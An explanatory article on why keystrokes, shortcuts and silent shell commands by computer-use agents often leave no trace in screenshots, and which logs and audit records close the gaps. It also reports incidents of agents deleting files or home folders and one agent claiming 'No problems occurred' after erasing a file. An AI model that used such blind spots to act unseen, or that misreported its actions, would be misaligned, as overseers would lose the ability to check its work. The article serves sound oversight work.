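# Keyboard shortcuts and typed text that leave no visible trace in screen captures of computer-use agents

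## How a keystroke gets from the model to the screen

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through screenshots, mouse actions and keystrokes. Suppose an agent has to answer a colleague's email asking for approval of a purchase. It clicks into the reply box, types "Approved", presses Ctrl+Enter, which sends the message in this mail program, and then takes a screenshot. The reply box closes when the message is sent, so the screenshot shows only the inbox. Someone who later has only that screenshot can't tell whether the agent sent a reply, discarded one or never wrote one.

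Computer-use agents are useful because they can work in applications that weren't built for automation. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API* describes an agent that looks at a screenshot and then clicks, types and scrolls much as a person would. OpenAI and Google offer models with the same ability. The model only produces text and has no connection to a keyboard, so a second program, the harness, carries out the actions the model requests on a real or virtual computer and returns the results. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a setup in which the developer's application receives the model's requests, translates them into operations on the machine, captures the results and sends them to the model, which then makes its next request. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model stops requesting actions.

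This arrangement also determines who holds the records of a session. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the screenshots, mouse actions and keyboard inputs stay in the developer's own environment, and Anthropic processes only the images and action requests that pass through its interface. The quality of the record therefore depends mostly on what the developer chose to save.

### The stages of one keystroke

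The Ctrl+Enter keystroke begins as a requested action, a short piece of structured text in the model's response. In Anthropic's format, the action is named `key` and has the value `ctrl+Return`. Nothing has happened on the computer yet. A saved copy of the response contains the exact key combination and may also contain a reason for it, since Google's current models attach an `intent` field to each action that explains the step. In OpenAI's format, each call carries a status. OpenAI explains that "completed" means the model has finished generating the call, but the harness still has to execute it.

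The harness then passes the request to a handler, the code that deals with that type of action. OpenAI's sample handlers for a Linux desktop use xdotool, a command-line program that simulates keyboard and mouse input. One version joins the key names and runs a single command, while another presses the keys in order and releases them in reverse. The handler may also have to translate key names, because the model can write CTRL and ENTER where Playwright, a widely used library for controlling browsers, expects Control and Enter. The harness can also refuse an action or pause for a person's approval at this stage. A record made in the handler can therefore include the command as it ran, the time, and any refusal or error, none of which are in the model's response.

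The command delivers input events to the operating system or the browser. An input event is a single key press or release, so Ctrl+Enter is four events: Ctrl down, Enter down, Enter up, Ctrl up. A program that listens for keyboard events can record each one with its time. A harness that drives a virtual machine usually produces events in the operating system, but one built on Playwright sends keys directly to the browser, so a recorder at the operating-system level would miss them. According to a comment in OpenAI's sample code, a process that fails may already have sent the key-down, so the handler releases the key regardless. Part of a keystroke may therefore have got through even when the log shows an error.

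From there the events go to the window or field that has keyboard focus, and the application there determines what the keys do. Ctrl+Enter sends a message in one program but inserts a line break or does nothing in another. A harness could record the focus by saving the accessibility tree just before the key press. The operating system provides this structured description of windows, controls and their values to screen readers and other assistive software, and it generally includes which control has the focus.

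If the reply box has the focus, the mail program sends the reply. The effect of a keystroke is this change in the state of an application, a file or an account, and the evidence for it lies outside the screen captures, such as a message in the Sent folder or an entry in the mail server's log. OpenAI's practice exercise for desktop control includes such a check. It types a note into a text editor and saves it, and the script then independently reads the file from the virtual desktop before reporting success.

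The application has something new to draw only after its state has changed, and its designers decide what it draws. Many mail programs show a small "Message sent" notice for a few seconds, which a continuous screen recording would probably catch. The environment Anthropic describes uses a virtual display with no monitor attached, so the notice appears and disappears unseen unless a person has connected to watch or a program is recording.

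In the last stage, the harness captures a frame, which is one still image of the screen. What the frame shows depends on when the harness takes it. Anthropic's sample code waits half a second after a click so that the interface can update, while Google's waits for the page to load and then for one more second. A frame taken too early shows the old screen, and one taken after a notice has faded doesn't show the notice. Frames can also be lost later. Long runs accumulate many screenshots, and Anthropic describes ways to remove older ones from the conversation to stay within request limits. A developer who keeps only the trimmed conversation will have fewer frames than the harness captured.

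### Requested, delivered, changed

To trace a keystroke through these stages, a reader of the records has to establish separately what the model requested, what the harness delivered, and what changed as a result. These usually match, but a record of one doesn't prove the others. For example, the saved responses could contain `ctrl+Return` even though the harness refused it, or the operating system could have received all four key events while the focus was in a search box.

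An input-event log, the timed record of an agent's keyboard and mouse activity, can hold either requested actions or delivered input events. The sample logging function in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* records the action, its parameters and its result, so it logs requests, each paired with an acknowledgement, the text or status a harness returns after an action. An acknowledgement such as "OK" does not show that the keystroke had any effect. Google advises developers to log both the actions the model suggested and all the actions the client executed, along with prompts, screenshots and safety responses. This is better because differences between the two lists show where the harness departed from the request. Neither list shows whether the actions had their intended effect, such as whether an email reached the Sent folder.

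### Why a click has a place on the picture and a keystroke has none

A mouse click has a position that a reviewer can mark on a screenshot. In the email example, the agent's first action might be a click at (640, 420), and a reviewer can draw a circle at that point on the preceding frame and see the reply box under it. Google's models give coordinates on a grid from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the screen size, so the harness converts them to pixels by dividing by 1,000 and multiplying by the screen's real width or height. On a 1440 by 900 screen, a click at (450, 120) lands at pixel (648, 108). Anthropic's coordinates are already in screenshot pixels, but they are optional, and a click without them happens wherever the mouse pointer is. In that case, the reviewer can find the position from the last action that moved the pointer.

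The requests to type "Approved" and press Ctrl+Enter contain the text and the keys but no screen coordinates, so their destination depends on what has focus at that moment. In Anthropic's example of a click followed by typing, the text goes into whatever the click focused. The click is therefore the best evidence of where the word went, if nothing moved the focus in between. A pop-up window that opened half a second after the click could take the focus, and the typing request would look the same in the log.

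A viewer for agent recordings can show "Ctrl+Enter" as a caption under a frame. The caption text has to come from a log because the frame contains no record of the keystroke, and the caption's position doesn't indicate which part of the interface received the keystroke.

Google's legacy typing action, `type_text_at`, took a pair of coordinates, and the harness clicked there before it typed. The current `type` action takes no coordinates. Browserless, a company that hosts browsers for automation, reports that the legacy model stopped working on July 28, 2026. Records from that model include a screen location for each piece of typed text, which newer records lack.

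### Keyboard actions in the three interfaces

All three companies now separate typing text from pressing keys, and none of them attaches a position to either.

| Interface | Typing text | Pressing keys | What goes back to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `type` | `key`, with an optional repeat count of up to 100; `hold_key`, for up to 300 seconds | A result for every action, with an image only for `screenshot` and `zoom` |
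| OpenAI | `type` | `keypress`, with a list of keys | One screenshot for the whole list of actions |
| Google | `type`, with an option to press Enter afterwards | `press_key`, `key_down`, `key_up`, `hotkey` | A result for every action; the sample code attaches a screenshot to each |

In the email example, then, the final keystroke would be a `key` action in a log from an Anthropic model, a `keypress` in one from OpenAI and a `hotkey` in one from Google. A search for key actions alone can miss something in Google's format. Its `type` action has a `press_enter` setting, so a request that looks like plain typing may also submit a form. (One requested action can expand into several keystrokes in other ways too, depending on the handler.)

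The values in the return column affect what a reviewer can expect to find. Anthropic's interface accepts a short text such as "OK" as the result of any keyboard action, so an agent could in principle press a dozen keys without producing a screenshot. Google's sample code, by contrast, takes one screenshot after all the actions in a turn and attaches it to every result. Three results may therefore look like a step-by-step visual record, but all three images show the screen after the last action.

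Keyboard actions are a significant part of these logs. Anthropic recommends prompting the model to use keyboard shortcuts when it has trouble operating dropdowns or scrollbars with the mouse, and suggests keys such as Page Down in applications where scrolling has no effect.

### Batches

A model can request several actions in one turn, called a batch, which the harness carries out in order. The whole email example fits into one batch: click, type, Ctrl+Enter, screenshot. Batching saves time because the model doesn't have to wait for a response after each step, but it leaves considerable gaps in the visual record. If the harness captures a frame only at the end, no frame shows the reply box with "Approved" in it, because the word was on the screen for only a fraction of a second. The frame before the batch shows the colleague's email, and the frame after it shows the inbox.

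OpenAI's interface used to produce more screenshots. The migration table in OpenAI's *Computer use* shows that each call contained one action in the preview version of the tool and contains a list of actions in the current version. Microsoft's guide describes the older loop, in which the application executes the action, captures a screenshot, sends it back and repeats. With that loop, the email example would leave three screenshots, showing the open reply box, then "Approved" typed in it, then the inbox. A reviewer could reconstruct most of what happened from those three, even without a log. According to Browserless' *OpenAI Computer Use Integration*, OpenAI shut down the preview model on July 23, 2026, and requests that use the old tool type no longer work.

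The model currently sends actions in a list, and the harness captures the screen after running the whole list. The model can include a `screenshot` action in the middle, but OpenAI's sample desktop handlers skip it and capture the screen only at the end. A request log from such a harness could therefore show a screenshot action between the typing and the Ctrl+Enter, even though the harness captured no image at that point.

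Anthropic requires the harness to run the actions in a batch in order, stop at the first failure, and still return a result for every action. For skipped actions, the result is a fixed text, "Not executed: an earlier computer action in this turn failed." A reviewer can use this text to identify keystrokes that the model requested but the harness never attempted. When an action raises an error in Google's sample code, the code records the error and continues to the next action, so a click that fails to reach the reply box doesn't prevent the typing that follows it.

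A `screenshot` action in the middle of an Anthropic batch gets its own image, and the model typically ends a batch with a screenshot. If it doesn't, the application can add one to the last result. Developers can also switch batches off, which limits the model to one action per turn. The model then always pauses after a keystroke, but the application can still answer a `key` action with plain text instead of an image. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a separate set of actions for work inside web pages, uses the same loop and kind of batch.

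Batches make it harder to supervise a run as well as to review it afterwards. One batch can complete a multistep task within a single turn, so Anthropic tells developers who require human confirmation for consequential actions to ask for it before each action. A person who approves the email batch only once, at the start, sees a screen with no reply on it.

OpenAI now recommends an approach for its GPT-6 Astra model that goes further than batches. The model writes a short program, and the harness runs it. OpenAI notes that one such call can combine actions, loops and conditional logic. Ctrl+Enter is then one line among many in a script, and the harness takes a screenshot only if the script requests one. If the Ctrl+Enter line is inside a condition, a reviewer cannot tell from the script alone whether the harness pressed the keys, and would need the script's output or a record of the delivered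 input events.

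## Shortcuts that act without changing the picture

Without an input-event log, a reviewer has to infer an agent's keystrokes by comparing consecutive frames. This can fail in two ways, which are easier to distinguish with some notation. Let s be the computer's state just before a key press, including everything that isn't on the screen, such as the clipboard, files on the disk and drafts on the mail server. Let T(s, k) be the state after the agent presses key k, and let R(s) be the image the harness captures in state s.

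In a hidden change, the key alters the state but not the image:

T(s, k) ≠ s, but R(T(s, k)) = R(s)

Copying text is an everyday example. When someone presses Ctrl+C with a word selected, the word replaces whatever was on the clipboard, but on the screen it stays highlighted just as it was before.

In an ambiguous change, the image does change, but a different key would have produced the same image while doing something else:

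R(T(s, k₁)) = R(T(s, k₂)), but T(s, k₁) ≠ T(s, k₂)

When a dialog asks whether to save a document before closing it, the keys for "Save" and "Don't save" both close the window and leave the same desktop on screen, but the file on disk is different.

Identical frames can also mean that the key did nothing, so T(s, k) = s. The frames alone therefore give a reviewer no reason to look for a hidden change. When a visible change is ambiguous, the reviewer can at least see that something happened and list the keys that could have caused it.

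R also depends on when the harness captures the screen, so the same keystroke can be ambiguous in one recording of a session and clear in another.

### Ctrl+Enter to send

Ctrl+Enter is a common shortcut for sending email. It appears in Google's Gmail guide, *Guide for screen reader users switching from Basic HTML view*, in Microsoft's *Keyboard shortcuts for Outlook*, and in Mozilla's list of shortcuts for Thunderbird.

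In the email example, suppose that the frame before the keystroke shows a compose window containing "Approved" and the frame after it shows the inbox. That is what a reviewer would expect if the agent sent the message. But the compose window would also be gone after several other keystrokes:

| Program | Keys | What happens to the message |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Ctrl+Enter | Gmail sends it |
| Gmail | Ctrl+Shift+D | Gmail discards the draft |
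| Gmail | Tab to the Send button, then Enter | Gmail sends it |
| Gmail | Tab to the Discard button, then Enter | Gmail discards the draft |
| Outlook | Ctrl+Enter | Outlook sends it |
| Outlook | Esc | The message closes unsent, and a draft may remain |
| Thunderbird | Ctrl+Enter | Thunderbird sends it |
| Thunderbird | Ctrl+Shift+Enter | Thunderbird puts it in the Outbox to send later |
| Thunderbird | Ctrl+W | The window closes unsent, usually after a question about saving |

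In Gmail, Ctrl+Enter sends a reply and Ctrl+Shift+D discards it, but both leave the agent's inbox on screen. A reviewer has to know which keys the agent pressed and which program was open. For example, Esc closes a new message in Outlook, whereas Google lists it as the key that moves focus to the latest chat or compose window in Gmail.

If the program returns to the conversation instead of the inbox, the reply may appear under the colleague's message, which is strong evidence that it was sent. Gmail also displays "Message sent" in the bottom left of the window, with options to undo or to view the message, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. The user can set the cancellation period to 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. The default is five, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*, and clicking Undo reopens the draft. A harness will probably catch the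 notice if it captures a frame a second after the keystroke, but probably not if the agent goes straight on to three more emails in the same batch. The notice doesn't repeat the recipient or the text, and the agent could still click Undo after the frame is captured.

Thunderbird asks for confirmation, at least at first. One of Mozilla's automated tests for the program presses Ctrl+Enter in a compose window and waits for a dialog with the question "Are you sure you are ready to send this message?" The test cancels the dialog once, accepts it the next time, and then accepts it with a checkbox ticked that turns the question off. From then on, Ctrl+Enter closes the window without asking. So on a freshly installed virtual machine, a frame captured just after Ctrl+Enter may show the dialog over an unsent message, while on a machine where someone once ticked the box, the same request sends the email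 at once. (The test doesn't rely on the closed window either. It also checks that the mail server received the message.)

The warning covers only immediate sending. In the Mozilla support forum thread *mail.warn_on_send_accel_key (advanced) setting*, a user complained that Ctrl+Shift+Enter gave no warning and that the message seemed to go silently to the Outbox. Another user replied that this made sense, since sending is generally irreversible and a message in the Outbox hasn't left yet. A reviewer can therefore see a compose window close with no prompt or error even though nobody has received an email.

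### Delete on a selected item

An agent selects an email in a list and presses Delete. The frame before the keypress shows the highlighted row, and in the frame after it the row is gone and the rows below have moved up. A reviewer can see that the message left the list but can't tell which key the agent pressed, because several keys have that effect.

In Thunderbird, Delete moves a message to the trash, where it can be restored, Shift+Delete bypasses the trash, and A archives the message. Mozilla marks the Shift+Delete entry "no Undo!". Microsoft makes the same distinction for Outlook, where Delete removes the selected message and Shift+Delete removes it permanently. A screenshot of the Thunderbird message list with the row missing is consistent with all three shortcuts, so it doesn't show whether the agent trashed, permanently deleted or archived the message.

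In Gmail, `e` archives a conversation and `#` deletes it. Both work only if someone has turned on keyboard shortcuts in the settings, and users can also assign different keys. A single typed letter in the log may therefore have archived an email or done nothing, depending on an account setting that no frame of the inbox shows.

After a deletion, programs often show a short notice of what happened, such as "Conversation archived", and some ask for confirmation before deleting permanently. If a frame shows either one, it is usually clear which key the agent pressed. A rising count next to the trash folder also helps, although it doesn't identify the message. A deletion can also be hidden when the selection extends beyond the visible part of the window, as with a long column in a spreadsheet. The visible cells may already have been empty, while the agent cleared hundreds of full ones further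 down.

What Delete removes depends on where the focus is. Mozilla's list gives messages, folders, attachments and selected search text as possible targets. Ctrl+A also depends on the focus. In Thunderbird, it selects all the text when someone is writing a message, but all the messages when the focus is in the message list. Agents often press Ctrl+A and then Delete, which is the usual way to clear a text field. If the focus were in the message list instead, the same keys would empty the mail folder.

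### Undo and Redo

Undo is difficult for a reviewer because it restores the earlier screen image along with the earlier state. If an agent archives an email and undoes the action before the next frame, the frames before and after are the same.

The text editor example shows what can remain. An agent opens a document that contains paragraphs A and B. It types a new paragraph C, selects B and deletes it, and then presses Ctrl+Z twice. Assume that the editor treats each edit as one step:

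| After this step | Text on the screen | Edits that Undo can reverse | Edits that Redo can restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the document | A, B | none | none |
| Typing C | A, B, C | typing C | none |
| Deleting B | A, C | typing C, deleting B | none |
| Ctrl+Z | A, B, C | typing C | deleting B |
| Ctrl+Z | A, B | none | typing C, then deleting B |

The first and last frames both show A and B. If s₀ is the starting state and s₄ the final state, then R(s₄) = R(s₀) but s₄ ≠ s₀, so the four steps together make a hidden change. Pressing the Redo shortcut (Ctrl+Y in many programs) twice would reveal it, because the document would then contain A and C. In a session where the agent had only opened and viewed the document, the same two presses would do nothing.

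In practice the frames may not match exactly. The text cursor may have moved, a restored paragraph may still be highlighted, and in some editors the Redo button in the toolbar turns from grey to active. An active Redo button is good evidence that the agent undid something, but it doesn't show what or how much. Many editors also split typing into smaller undo steps, so removing a long paragraph can take a dozen presses of Ctrl+Z. In that case, if the log shows only two presses, some of C was still there.

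The undo history doesn't last long, either. In most editors, typing one new character clears everything Redo could have restored, and closing the document often clears the rest, so a reviewer who opens the file the next day will usually find no undo history. But traces may survive elsewhere. If the agent removed B with Ctrl+X instead of Delete, the clipboard still holds the paragraph after the undo, because Undo doesn't change the clipboard. An online editor that saves continuously may have stored the version without B, and a coworker who had the document open may have seen B disappear and return.

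The shortcut for Redo is also less standard than the one for Undo. According to Microsoft, Ctrl+Z in new Outlook reverses the most recent action and Ctrl+Y repeats it. The same article also lists Ctrl+Y as the shortcut for going to the folder pane. Thunderbird's list gives Ctrl+Y only as Redo. In Gmail, the letter `z` undoes the last action, but only when keyboard shortcuts are turned on.

### Tab, then Enter or Space

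Tab moves the focus from one control to the next, and Enter or Space activates the focused control. In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system that labels logged actions by what they accomplish. Its rules label Enter or Space on a button as a selection, as they do a mouse click. Unlike a click, Tab and Enter carry no coordinates, so the only visible link between the keystroke and the button is the focus outline, a thin border or glow around the control that will receive the key.

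A screenshot taken between Tab and Enter would show the focus outline, and the reviewer could read the label on the outlined button. But agents often send both keys in one batch, so no such screenshot exists. Some applications also draw the outline so faintly that it disappears when the harness scales the screenshot down, and others don't draw one.

In Gmail's compose window, the Send and Discard buttons are both below the message, with formatting buttons between them, according to Google's guide for screen reader users. If an agent starts in the message text and presses Tab followed by Enter, the number of Tab presses determines which button it activates. The frame before shows the finished message, and the frame after shows the inbox. Even with the log, the reviewer has to count the Tab presses and know the order in which Tab visited the controls in that version of Gmail. When one request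 can repeat a key, as with Anthropic's `key` action, the reviewer can easily mistake repeated presses for a single press.

Forms and settings pages have the same problem. To finish changing Gmail's inbox settings by keyboard, the user tabs to "Save changes" and presses Enter, and the focus returns to the list of conversations. If a settings page returns to the same view after both Save and Cancel, the final frame doesn't show which one the user chose. The reviewer would need to reopen the settings to check whether the changes were saved.

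### Ctrl+S to save

Saving a document is almost invisible on screen. When the agent presses Ctrl+S, the file on disk changes, but the document looks the same because it already showed the latest edits. Applications don't have to indicate that the file has changed.

Many applications do show a visible change when a document is saved. Some text editors put an asterisk or a dot in the title bar or on the tab while a document has unsaved edits and remove it after saving. Others briefly show "Saved" at the bottom of the window. If the document has no name yet, Ctrl+S typically opens a dialog that asks for one, which is easy to see in a recording.

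A missing asterisk doesn't prove that the agent saved its work. In some editors, undoing every edit since the last save also removes the asterisk, because the text matches the file again. If the edits were in a part of the document outside the window, the frame looks the same whether the agent saved them or undid them. The application may also have saved automatically, and the missing asterisk doesn't show the folder or file format.

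Ctrl+S can also do different things within a single program. In Thunderbird, it saves a draft while the agent is writing, but in the message list it saves the selected message as a file. In the email example, if the agent pressed Ctrl+S and then closed the window, the frames would again show a compose window and then an inbox, but the word "Approved" would be in the Drafts folder.

An agent may not have saved its work even when saving was the obvious next step. In *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), researchers recorded 16 people doing 60 everyday tasks on Windows and then gave the same tasks to computer-use agents. The agents repeatedly completed every step but the last, for example exporting a document to PDF without clicking "Save", or changing a setting without clicking "Apply". The researchers judged the agents' success from recordings, partly by whether the visible part of the screen showed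 the right final state. This method detects a dialog left open more reliably than a missing Ctrl+S, so the recordings could contain more of these failures than the researchers could spot.

### Why agents use shortcuts

People use shortcuts mainly to save time. Microsoft says they are more efficient for many users and an essential alternative to the mouse, which they are for someone who can't see the pointer. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compared three screen reader users converting a spreadsheet to another format. One pressed F12, which opens the Save As dialog directly, and needed 42 actions for the whole conversion. Another opened the File menu with Alt+F, then pressed A, and needed 70. The third went through the menu item by item and needed 100.

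A shortcut saves an agent time mainly by reducing the number of steps, since a simulated key press takes about as long as a simulated click. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed an open-source agent on 37 desktop tasks and found that carrying out actions took no more than 2.3% of the time in any application, while calls to the model for planning and for checking the previous step took between 75% and 94%. One shortcut that replaces three clicks through a menu can therefore save two rounds of planning, checking and screenshots, unless the harness already batches the clicks. Even the best agents they examined took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as the tasks required, which left room for such savings.

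The other reason to use shortcuts is that some targets are small or hidden. To click on a menu item, the model has to find it in the screenshot and give coordinates that hit it, and a nested menu isn't in the screenshot until something opens it. A shortcut needs no coordinates. Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)* already advised trying keyboard shortcuts for dropdowns and scrollbars. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes a guide for scoring agents' plans that describes keyboard shortcuts and terminal commands as typically faster and more reliable than navigating a graphical interface. The guide gives scorers this as an assumption, without measurements, but a developer who trained or selected agents with such scores would be rewarding shortcuts.

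Some guidance goes further and builds the shortcuts into the setup. *Quickstart (Typescript)*, from Steel, a company that hosts browsers for agents, includes a prompt that tells the model to clear every input with Ctrl+A and Delete before typing, and to batch related actions because each call is slow. The guide's harness code, written for Google's legacy model, also adds shortcuts itself. When the model asks to type text at a position, the harness clicks there, presses Ctrl+A and Backspace, types the text, presses Enter, waits a second and captures one frame. It clears the field and presses Enter unless the model switches those steps off. When the model asks to open a web address, the harness presses Ctrl+L, types the address and presses Enter. A log of the model's requested actions would not contain these added shortcuts.

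### How often agents use them

The most detailed hotkey counts come from the A11y-CUA recordings. The researchers ran two models from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, in three setups: with mouse and keyboard, with only the keyboard and a screen reader, and with a magnified screen. They counted any combination of Ctrl, Alt, Shift or the Windows key with another key as a hotkey.

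| Who did the tasks | Hotkeys per task, on average |
|---|---|
| Sighted people | 0.8 |
| Blind and low-vision people | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mouse and keyboard | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, keyboard only | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, magnified screen | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, mouse and keyboard | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, keyboard only | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, magnified screen | 2.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never used a hotkey in 60 tasks when it had a mouse and the screen was at normal size. It pointed at menus and toolbar buttons, and it typed out long web addresses that people would have copied and pasted. Under the other conditions it used seven or eight hotkeys per task, so the setup mattered more than any fixed habit. Qwen used 13.4 per task because it kept pressing Alt+Tab to find the right window, and it failed every task in that setup.

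The zero excludes Enter, Delete and Tab pressed on their own, which this study doesn't count as hotkeys, although they can send, remove or submit things just as combinations can. The prompt for the mouse-and-keyboard setup also told the model to request a new screenshot after every action, whereas a batch runs several actions without a screenshot after each one. Newer models that send several actions per turn, or that write scripts as OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra, may use shortcuts quite differently.

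People don't seem to use shortcuts heavily in recordings either. *OpenCUA* (2025) gives the mix of actions in 41,428 computer tasks recorded to train agents. Clicks made up more than 60% of the actions on Ubuntu, Windows and macOS, so an agent trained on such recordings will learn mostly to click. Hotkeys were more common on macOS than on the other two.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues come closer to measuring hidden changes. They reanalysed 30 of the A11y-CUA tasks and counted the actions, including clicks, that had no recorded consequence in the interface. The share was 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with mouse and keyboard, 16.7% for the same model with the keyboard only, 4.3% for sighted people and 21.1% for blind people. These figures include keys that did nothing at all. A language model assigned the labels from event logs without looking at screenshots, and it agreed with human annotators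 on about 87% of consequences. The figures roughly indicate how often a reviewer will see an action with no visible result, and they suggest that this happens about three times as often when an agent uses only the keyboard.

The results differ for programs that run inside a terminal and accept only keystrokes. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) compares people and an agent on 84 tasks in such programs. The agent mostly typed text and rarely went back to correct it. Ordinary printable characters made up 73.6% of the agent's input and 42.6% of people's. Deletion keys made up 0.9% and 8.2%, and navigation keys 14.2% and 42.4%, respectively.

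## Terminal commands that print nothing

A terminal window displays typed commands as text, so a frame of one usually shows more about an agent's keystrokes than a frame of a mail program does. Suppose a computer-use agent has a terminal open in the folder `/home/agent/invoices`, which contains `march.pdf` and `april.pdf`. It types `rm -f ma`, presses Tab to complete the file name, and presses Enter. `rm` is the Unix command for deleting files, and the `-f` option stops it from asking for confirmation. The window then shows two lines:

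```
invoices$ rm -f march.pdf
invoices$
```

The second line is a new prompt, which means the shell, the program that reads and runs commands, is ready for the next one. The file `march.pdf` no longer exists, but nothing in the window confirms that, so a reviewer has to infer it from the command.

### Why successful commands are silent

Unix programmers chose this silence deliberately. Eric Raymond's Rule of Silence, in *Chapter 1. Philosophy* of *The Art of Unix Programming*, is that a program should print nothing unless there is something unexpected to report. He explains, in Linuxtopia's copy of the book, that early Unix users worked on slow printing terminals, where every unnecessary line wasted their time. He thinks the rule is still useful because programs often use each other's output as input, and extra text gets in the way.

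The Open Group's POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (2024) requires `rm` to print the names of deleted files only if the user adds the `-v` option. By contrast, `make`, which builds software, prints each command before running it, and according to *21.1 Make is verbose by default*, POSIX requires this too.

Every program also returns a number, called the exit status, when it ends. According to GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status*, the number in Bash, a widely used Linux shell, is between 0 and 255, where zero means success and anything else means failure. For instance, Bash returns 127 when it can't find a command. Bash stores the last command's status in the variable `$?` without displaying it, and the next command replaces the value. A frame therefore shows the exit status only if the agent printed it or the prompt includes it.

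In the example the exit status is 0, but that doesn't prove that `rm` deleted anything, because `-f` also suppresses the error for a missing file:

| Command | Did `march.pdf` exist? | Printed | Exit status | Change in the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm march.pdf` | Yes | Nothing | 0 | File deleted |
| `rm march.pdf` | No | An error message | Above 0 | None |
| `rm -f march.pdf` | Yes | Nothing | 0 | File deleted |
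| `rm -f march.pdf` | No | Nothing | 0 | None |

With `rm -f`, the frame and the exit status are the same whether or not there was a file to delete. If the frame shows `rm -f march.pdf`, the agent could have typed the full name of a file that was never there. An input-event log would help if it showed that the agent typed `ma` and pressed Tab, since Bash normally completes this to `march.pdf` only if the file exists.

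A command that returns a failure status may still have changed something. When `rm` can't delete one file in a list, it prints an error and goes on to the next, so it may have deleted all the others. The status can also belong to a different command. If a harness has Bash run `rm -f march.pdf; ls` as one line, the harness receives only the status of `ls`, which lists the files in a folder.

The Unix command for moving files, `mv`, also prints nothing when it succeeds. The command `mv april.pdf archive` moves the file into the folder `archive` if that folder exists, and otherwise renames the file to `archive`. The AI Incident Database describes a similar accident on Windows, where Google's Gemini command-line agent tried to move a set of files into a folder that didn't exist. Each file got the same new name and overwrote the one before it, leaving only the last file.

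### Commands that never reach the display

Many harnesses also give the model a shell tool, which takes a command as text, runs it in the background and returns whatever the command prints. The first sample request in Anthropic's computer-use documentation includes a Bash tool and a text editor tool, which Anthropic says Claude typically uses alongside computer use. Nous Research instructs the model in its Hermes Agent harness to run shell commands with a terminal tool instead of typing them into a terminal window.

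An agent can delete `march.pdf` through a shell tool without an open terminal window or any key presses from the harness. The frames before and after look the same unless something on the display depends on the file, such as a file manager window that shows its icon. An input-event log that covers only the mouse and keyboard won't contain the command either. The command is recorded in the model's saved response as a request to the shell tool, so a reviewer needs the requests for every tool in the session.

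The model receives an empty result, or a placeholder if the harness adds one. The screen also shows no prompt with the current folder. If the tool keeps one shell open between requests, `rm -f march.pdf` runs in whichever folder the agent last switched to, and the reviewer has to search the earlier requests for the `cd` command that changed the folder.

The lack of information misleads agents as well as reviewers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 68% of the reports that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The study gives reviewers reason to distrust an agent's statement that a command worked, but it doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes, because people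 tend to report the cases that went badly.

### The typed line and the command that ran

Even a complete key log may not contain the command that ran, because the shell can change the line before or after the agent presses Enter.

| Keys the agent presses | Line on the screen | What runs |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -f ma`, Tab, Enter | `rm -f march.pdf` | `rm` with `-f` and `march.pdf` |
| Up, Enter | The previous command | The previous command again |
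| `rec`, Enter | `rec` | `asciinema rec`, if someone has defined that alias |
| `rm -f *.pdf`, Enter | `rm -f *.pdf` | `rm` with the name of every visible PDF in the folder |
| `rm -f "$OLD"`, Enter | `rm -f "$OLD"` | `rm` with the current value of the variable `OLD` |
| `./tidy.sh`, Enter | `./tidy.sh` | The commands in that file |

Tab completion and history recall change the line on screen, so a frame shows more of the command than the key log does. (Editors and other graphical programs also complete and correct text as someone types.) In the other rows, the frame and the key log both contain only the short form. An alias, such as the `rec` example from the documentation for asciinema, a terminal session recorder, is a short name for a longer command. It is usually defined in a settings file, so a reviewer needs a copy of that file from the time of the session.

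Variables and other substitutions in shell commands have led agents to delete home folders by mistake. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell replaces an unquoted tilde with the path of the user's home folder, so the command deleted that folder instead. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, whom Willison (2026) quotes, described a similar mistake by GPT-5.6. The model tried to change the variable `HOME`, which normally holds the path of the home folder, to create a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder. A reviewer who reads `$HOME` in a command needs to know its value when the command ran.

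A short command can run a script that does much more than the command shows. In the Cursor forum post *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*, a user had asked the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, to package some files for release. The agent wrote a script and ran it with a command that contained the script's name, a source folder and a version number. By default, the script emptied the folder where the user kept daily notes, then wrote its output there. The command contained neither the word "delete" nor the name of that folder. To work out what happened, a reviewer needs the script as it was when the agent ran it.

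### Recorders and system logs

The programs that record terminal activity store different parts of it. For the deletion of `march.pdf`, they would hold the following:

| Record | If the agent typed into a terminal window | If it used a shell tool |
|---|---|---|
| `script` or asciinema, default settings | `rm -f march.pdf` and the next prompt | Nothing |
| `script` or asciinema, with input recording | The same, plus `rm -f ma`, Tab, Enter | Nothing |
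| `pam_tty_audit` | `rm -f ma`, Tab, Enter | Usually nothing |
| sudo logs | Nothing, because the agent didn't use sudo | Nothing |
| Audit rule for program starts | `rm` with `-f` and `march.pdf`, and the folder | The same, often with the start of the shell |
| Audit rule for changes in the folder | The deletion of `march.pdf` and whether it succeeded | The same |

The first two rows apply only if someone started the recorder before the agent typed the command. Both `script` and asciinema save the terminal's display for replay. The recording includes the typed command only because the terminal normally displays each character as the agent types it. To save the keystrokes themselves, the user has to add an option, such as `--log-in` for `script` (*script(1)*) or `--capture-input` for asciinema (Arch Linux's *asciinema-record(1)*). Input recording is off by default in asciinema because the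 input may be sensitive.

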